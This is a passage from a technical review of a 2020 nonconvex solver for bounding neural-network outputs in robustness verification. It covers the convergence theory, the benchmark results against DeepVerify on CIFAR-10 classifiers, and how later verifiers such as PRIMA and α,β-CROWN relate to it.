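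*Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) gives convergence rates for nonconvex problems that become convex after an invertible change of variables. The change must keep any two points a distance d apart at least m·d apart, for some m > 0. Under this condition and some regularity, every stationary point is a global minimum. This can fail when m = 0. The paper's example is cos x on [0, 2π], which is convex in the variable cos(x/2) but has a stationary point at x = 0 that is a maximum.

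For the two curves, changing θ by d at fixed s moves z by d times the width of the interval. So m cannot exceed the smallest width, which is zero at s = ±1. If s stays away from those points, m has the same role as γ, and the rates have the same form. Without noise in the gradients, the number of iterations in the 2024 analysis grows as L/(m²ε), up to logarithmic factors.

*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to problems with nonconvex constraints and suggests two ways to relax invertibility. The change of variables need only be invertible near each point, or a generalised inverse could select one preimage for each point, provided that the selection doesn't change too fast. Neither helps at the tip where the upper and lower curves meet, because many values of θ give the same point there.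 Just inside the tip, a point on the upper curve, where θ is 1, can also be arbitrarily close to a point on the lower curve, where θ is 0.

Both papers also cover functions with kinks, but only if adding a large enough multiple of the squared distance makes the function convex. The two-unit example doesn't meet this condition because, when θ₁ > θ₂, ψ₀ contains a negative multiple of |s|. This creates an upward-pointing kink, which adding a multiple of the squared distance can't remove.

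### How large the constants can be

A problem with no spurious stationary points can still be slow to solve. The 2024 paper on hidden convexity cites a function, due to Jarre, with a single minimum and a well-behaved change of variables. From one particular starting point, any descent method needs a number of iterations exponential in the dimension to reduce the function's value by 75%.

The constants in Bunel and colleagues' theorems can also be exponential in the number of variables n. In their example, z₁ = s, each later zᵢ equals 2zᵢ₋₁, and the objective is zₙ²/2. Each function is well behaved on its own, but composing them doubles the value with each added variable, so the smoothness constant L grows as 4ⁿ (4ⁿ⁻¹ for the functions as printed). This particular problem is easy, since one step of size 1/L lands exactly on s = 0. Problems with both steep and flat directions are harder, because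 the steep directions limit the step size for all of them. The appendix bounds another constant by a multiple of (1 + B)³ⁿ, which grows eightfold with each added variable even when B = 1.

In a network, n is the number of units, which may be in the thousands. But the doubling in the example requires a chain in which every variable feeds into the next, and the longest chain in a layered network has only as many links as there are layers. The true constants should therefore grow with depth and the size of the weights, and far more slowly than the bounds grow with n.

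The kink in the ReLU makes L infinite, so the theorems don't strictly apply to ReLU networks. If a smooth approximation rounds off the corner over an interval of width τ, the slope changes from 0 to 1 within that interval, so the curvature is 1/τ. A closer approximation has a smaller τ, which makes L larger and the guarantee weaker.

The chain problem shows that a poor starting point can matter in practice as well as in the bounds. Descent solves it in one step from x₁ = 0 with every θ at 1. If every θ starts at 1/2 instead, the derivative with respect to each θᵢ is −1/2ⁿ⁻² and the derivative with respect to x₁ is −1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 20, these are about −4 × 10⁻⁶ and −2 × 10⁻⁶, and steps of size 1 take roughly 7,600 iterations to reach the optimum. The derivatives are this small because the problem is nearly degenerate at this start, where the interval for xᵢ has width 1 + xᵢ₋₁, which halves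 at every link. All the derivatives have the right sign, so a single step of size 2¹⁹ would solve the problem, and a line search that tried very large steps first could find it. The paper does not include these calculations for θ = 1/2. Its only remark on how the reformulation handles the chain problem is that one sufficiently large step solves it.

The size of the constants also concerned the NeurIPS reviewers of Bunel and colleagues' paper. One pointed to the ε⁻³ rate and asked whether the method was better in theory than primal-dual hybrid gradient, a standard first-order method. The authors' rebuttal satisfied this reviewer about the comparison and about the proof for the versions with momentum and backtracking. Another reviewer could not see why projected gradient descent on such a nonconvex function should make enough progress at each step. It does because the guaranteed decrease δ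 depends on the smoothness of ψ₀, not on its convexity. This reviewer raised the score from 5 to 6 after the rebuttal.

It did less to address the other complaints. A third reviewer found it very difficult to judge how realistic the assumptions were or how anyone would verify them, called readability "a serious concern", and thought the work better suited to a journal. A fourth liked the idea but could not verify the long proof. The first reviewer had also asked why the method worked so much better in practice than its theory suggested, and whether degenerate cases don't arise in practice. The meta-reviewer reported a consensus on weak acceptance and asked for clearer writing.

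## How well did it bound real networks, and what became of it?

Bunel and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 image classifiers that they had trained on adversarial examples. The tiny network had one hidden layer of 100 units, the small one had 8,308 hidden units and the medium one had 46,912. Each came in a ReLU version and a SoftPlus version. SoftPlus, log(1 + eᵃ), is smooth and stays close to the ReLU except near zero, so the SoftPlus networks satisfy the smoothness condition in the theory.

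The solver tested as NonConvex was the simple algorithm without the escape routines. It used FISTA, a version of projected gradient descent with momentum, and chose each step size by line search. A run ended after 50 steps, or earlier if the relative duality gap fell below 1%. DeepVerify, the specialised dual solver, ran for up to 500 steps. It has no natural stopping rule, so the authors let it stop once its bound reached NonConvex's final one.

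| Network | Interval bound propagation | DeepVerify | NonConvex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ReLU | 17.0 | 13.7 in 349 ms | 5.68 in 91 ms |
| Small ReLU | 743 | 544 in 711 ms | 435 in 177 ms |
| Medium ReLU | 2.4 million | 1.6 million in 1.1 s | 1.5 million in 175 ms |
| Tiny SoftPlus | 18.3 | 13.7 in 414 ms | 5.97 in 7.8 ms |
| Small SoftPlus | 6,500 | 5,100 in 855 ms | 3,930 in 65 ms |
| Medium SoftPlus | 2.0 billion | 1.5 billion in 1.7 s | 1.3 billion in 214 ms |

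The table gives the average bound and the average time to compute it. Interval bound propagation took 2.5 to 5.5 ms. The paper doesn't state the sign convention, but the tighter methods give smaller numbers, so these must be upper bounds on the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, which an attacker tries to maximise. A proof of robustness needs a negative bound.

On all six networks, NonConvex was about 4 to 53 times faster than DeepVerify and its average bound was tighter. On the tiny ReLU network, the general-purpose solver ECOS took 43 seconds to find the relaxation's optimum, 5.64, and SCS, another general-purpose solver, took 170 seconds. NonConvex closed more than 99% of the gap between the interval bound and that optimum, compared with 29% for DeepVerify.

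Neither general solver was practical to run on the larger networks. Both ran through CVXPY, a modelling package, so some of their time may have been spent building the problem rather than solving it. jax_verify's *API Reference*, the documentation of a later DeepMind library, says that CVXPY is slow at defining large numbers of constraints. The test didn't include a commercial solver such as Gurobi.

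### Few steps, but expensive ones

| Network | NonConvex: average steps | NonConvex: stopped early | DeepVerify: average steps | DeepVerify: stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ReLU | 18 | 73% | 384 | 37% |
| Small ReLU | 9 | 97% | 500 | 0% |
| Medium ReLU | 5 | 100% | 284 | 63% |
| Tiny SoftPlus | 4 | 100% | 467 | 14% |
| Small SoftPlus | 7 | 100% | 500 | 0% |
| Medium SoftPlus | 25 | 59% | 500 | 0% |

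NonConvex is faster only because it takes fewer steps. Dividing the average times by the average step counts in the two tables gives 2 to 35 ms per step for NonConvex and 0.9 to 3.9 ms for DeepVerify. On the same network, NonConvex's steps took between 2 and 14 times as long, although the paper describes the time per step as roughly the same for both methods. The line search probably slows NonConvex's steps, because every trial step size needs another forward pass. The search began at a step size of 100 and multiplied it by 0.8 at each trial, so reaching 0.01 takes about 41 trials.

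The weakest result is on the medium SoftPlus network, where 41% of runs used all 50 steps without reaching a 1% gap. Averaged over all runs, the count was 25 steps, so the successful runs took only about eight. On the tiny ReLU network, successful runs took about six steps and the other 27% didn't finish in 50. The ReLU failures may be due to a kink, which can keep the lower bound from becoming tight. The SoftPlus network is smooth, so its failures must have another cause, possibly the smoothness constant, which can grow quickly with depth.

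According to the paper's text, DeepVerify never stopped early on any network but the tiny one, yet the paper's table lists a 63% early-stopping rate for the medium ReLU network. If the table is right, DeepVerify's bound was at least as tight as NonConvex's in those cases, and the claim that NonConvex "always produces tighter bounds" holds only for the averages. DeepVerify still needed about 157 steps in those cases, which would take about 0.6 seconds at its average pace, compared with 0.175 seconds for NonConvex.

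### Was DeepVerify a fair opponent?

With enough steps and good multipliers, DeepVerify reaches the same optimal bound on a ReLU network as NonConvex. Bunel and colleagues suggested that DeepVerify stalled because its objective is extremely non-smooth. They also noted that a good starting point is hard to guess because its multipliers can take any value. For NonConvex, starting every mixing variable at 1/2 worked well.

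Another possible explanation is the step size. DeepVerify used the Adam optimiser with a step size that started at 0.01 and fell tenfold every 100 steps. Adam usually moves each multiplier by no more than about the step size, so a multiplier could move only about 1.1 in the whole run, with nine-tenths of that in the first 100 steps. The best multipliers may be much further away in a network whose bounds reach the millions. A second run with a slower schedule would have distinguished between the two explanations.

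*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021), which Bunel also co-authored, gives a more favorable account of DeepVerify. It describes the bounds from DeepVerify and the later Lagrangian decomposition as very close to the optimum of the triangle relaxation, in a fraction of the time that general solvers need. This is hard to reconcile with a solver that covered 29% of the distance on a network with 100 hidden units. The networks and settings differ, so the 2021 account doesn't refute the 2020 result, but it suggests that the factors of 4 to 53 depend on how well DeepVerify was tuned.

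The authors also tried primal-dual hybrid gradient, the standard first-order method that a reviewer had asked about. It failed to converge within 100,000 iterations on the problems they tested, and they left it out of the tables. The implementation was internal to the company, so outsiders can't check whether the method or the code caused the failure.

### Bounds in the millions

On the medium ReLU network, the average bound allows the rival's score to exceed the correct class's score by 1.5 million. Verifying a property requires a bound below zero, so a bound this large proves nothing about a classifier. A 1% gap isn't demanding at this scale either, since it amounts to 15,000. Even on the tiny network, the relaxation's optimum averages 5.64, so no solver for this relaxation could have proved the average property. Some individual properties may have had negative bounds, but the paper reports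 neither the share of images verified nor the perturbation size ε for this test.

Much of the looseness on the larger networks probably comes from the limits l and u on each pre-activation, which Bunel and colleagues computed by interval bound propagation for every solver. These limits are exact in the first hidden layer, where each pre-activation is a weighted sum of pixels, and the tiny network has no other hidden layer. In deeper networks the intervals widen from layer to layer, which makes the triangle relaxations looser.

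Tighter limits would require two more minimisations per unit. For the medium network, that would be 93,824 problems per image, or about four and a half hours at 175 ms each. The time could be far shorter, because the problems for early layers are smaller and a GPU can solve many at once. Salman and colleagues' 22 CPU-years included this work, whereas the 2020 test timed only the last step, bounding the output.

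### How close did the solver come to degenerate points?

The simple algorithm's guarantee holds only if it stays away from degenerate points, which for an undecided unit can occur only at the two ends of its range. Bunel and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each unit's value to the nearer end, as a fraction of the range. On the medium SoftPlus network, this distance stayed above zero for every unit throughout the run, so the solver never reached a degenerate point.

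(The same measure would give false alarms for ReLUs. A unit that is off has the value 0, the lower end of its range, even when its bounding functions are far apart.)

In the appendix, Bunel and colleagues repeat the test on networks trained with interval bound propagation to withstand perturbations of 8/255. Units in these networks do come close to potentially degenerate points, which they warn might call for their more elaborate Algorithm 3, but the effect on convergence was small. Between 98% and 100% of runs reached a duality gap below 0.0001, in 5 to 10 steps on average. NonConvex was about 4 to 66 times as fast as DeepVerify. DeepVerify matched NonConvex's bound in over 90% of cases on the tiny networks but in none on the small and medium SoftPlus networks.

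Training had already made the interval bounds on these networks nearly as tight as the relaxation's optimum, so solving the relaxation could tighten them only slightly. A fast solver matters most on networks where interval bounds fail but the relaxation is still accurate enough to prove something. The test included no network that was clearly of this kind.

### The library and later citations

DeepMind released an implementation of the method in its open-source verification library, *jax_verify*. The README lists "Non-convex (Bunel et al 2020)" as one of nine methods, alongside interval bound propagation, CROWN and the triangle relaxation solved with CVXPY. The stable API reference documents functions for several of the others but not for this one. According to a notice on a copy of the library's GitHub page, the owner archived the repository on 21 October 2024, making it read-only.

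Later papers cite the method more often than they test it. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), which introduced the Functional Lagrangian for verifying probabilistic properties and is also part of the library, lists the 2020 paper in its references. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) cite it among seven works that turn verification into a problem solvable in polynomial time. Their experiments compare PRIMA with other verifiers. De Palma and colleagues' paper shares an author with the 2020 paper, but its main experiments use Gurobi and the Lagrangian decomposition as baselines and leave out NonConvex. None of these papers shows how the method compares with later solvers.

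### Tighter relaxations

PRIMA and De Palma and colleagues' solvers both give up the triangle relaxation. PRIMA relaxes small groups of units together, usually three at a time, which captures dependencies that separate triangles miss. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 units, larger than the medium network of the 2020 test, Müller and colleagues used PRIMA to prove robustness to perturbations of 2/255 for 483 of the 631 images that the network classified correctly, taking 176 seconds per image. At most 613 of the 631 could be robust. The network, its training and possibly the perturbation size differ from those in the 2020 test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that useful proofs were possible for a network this large.

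PRIMA still had to solve a linear program on a CPU at the end, which Müller and colleagues named as their main bottleneck. They proposed adopting the GPU solver from a rival verifier, β-CROWN, which verified 493 images on the same network in 164 seconds each.

De Palma and colleagues built dual solvers for the relaxation that treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it. They tested these solvers inside branch and bound, which splits an undecided ReLU into two cases, on and off, and bounds each separately. It discards a case whose lower bound is positive and splits the others again. In the example of two units that both equal ReLU(s), one split is enough to show that their difference is 0, because both equal s when s ≥ 0 and both equal 0 when s ≤ 0. The triangle relaxation alone could only give a lower bound of −1/2.

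Branch and bound computes a new bound for each case, so both speed and tightness matter. On a network with 3,172 ReLUs, it examined about 82,700 cases per property on average with the Lagrangian decomposition and ran out of time on 22% of properties. With the tighter bounds, it examined about 9,500 and ran out of time on 7%. Tightening the bounds further didn't always help, because the extra time per case could exceed the time saved by examining fewer cases.

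### α,β-CROWN and the dual side

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024. Its α part works on the same triangles as NonConvex, but from the dual side. CROWN bounds each undecided ReLU from below by a line αa, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. α-CROWN treats these slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent. In the two-unit example, the bound as a function of the slope is

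−1/2 − |α − 1/2|,

so ascent from α = 0 raises it from −1 to −1/2, the optimum of the relaxation. With l and u fixed, the best slopes always give that optimum. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes behind l and u at the same time, which tightens the triangles themselves and can take the bound past the optimum for the original limits.

The two methods are closely related. Suppose NonConvex has moved every mixing variable to the end that its rate yᵢ favours. Its lower bound for a ReLU network is then a CROWN bound, in which the slope is 1 for units that are on at the current point and 0 for units that are off. NonConvex finds these slopes by searching for the worst input, while α-CROWN searches over the slopes directly and can settle on values in between. In exchange, NonConvex gets a feasible solution and a duality gap, so it can tell when further work on the relaxation is pointless. (This comparison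 follows from the formulas and isn't in the 2020 paper.)

Dual methods suit branch and bound better than NonConvex does. Fixing a unit as on adds the condition a ≥ 0, which depends jointly on the input and all the earlier units. In stagewise form, the unit's lower function becomes max(a, 0) and its upper function becomes a, so the interval is empty whenever a is negative, which breaks Assumption 3. The solver could drop the condition and set z = a, but the bound might then be too loose. In the two-unit example, z₁ can be on and z₂ off only at s = 0, where the difference is 0. Without the conditions, the difference is s, which can be as low as −1. The solver could restrict S instead in this example, but a condition on a unit in a deeper layer isn't a separate limit on each pixel. A dual method needs only one more multiplier per split, and these multipliers are the β in β-CROWN. This may be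 one reason why NonConvex didn't become part of such verifiers, although this explanation doesn't appear in any of the papers here.

Later work on these verifiers added cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations of unit values from the relaxation. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives them from cases that branch and bound has already ruled out. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that most leading verifiers by then combined layer-by-layer bounds with branch and bound. Its preliminary experiments found that rounding errors can make several of them return unsound results. NonConvex's lower bound, too, is a proof only if the arithmetic used to compute it is exact or allows for rounding.

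General linear programming solvers have also changed since the 2020 test. Hinder later co-developed PDLP, a solver for very large linear programs that adds restarts and rescaling to primal-dual hybrid gradient, and other developers have written GPU versions. The internal code's failure in 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how such a solver would perform on these relaxations now.
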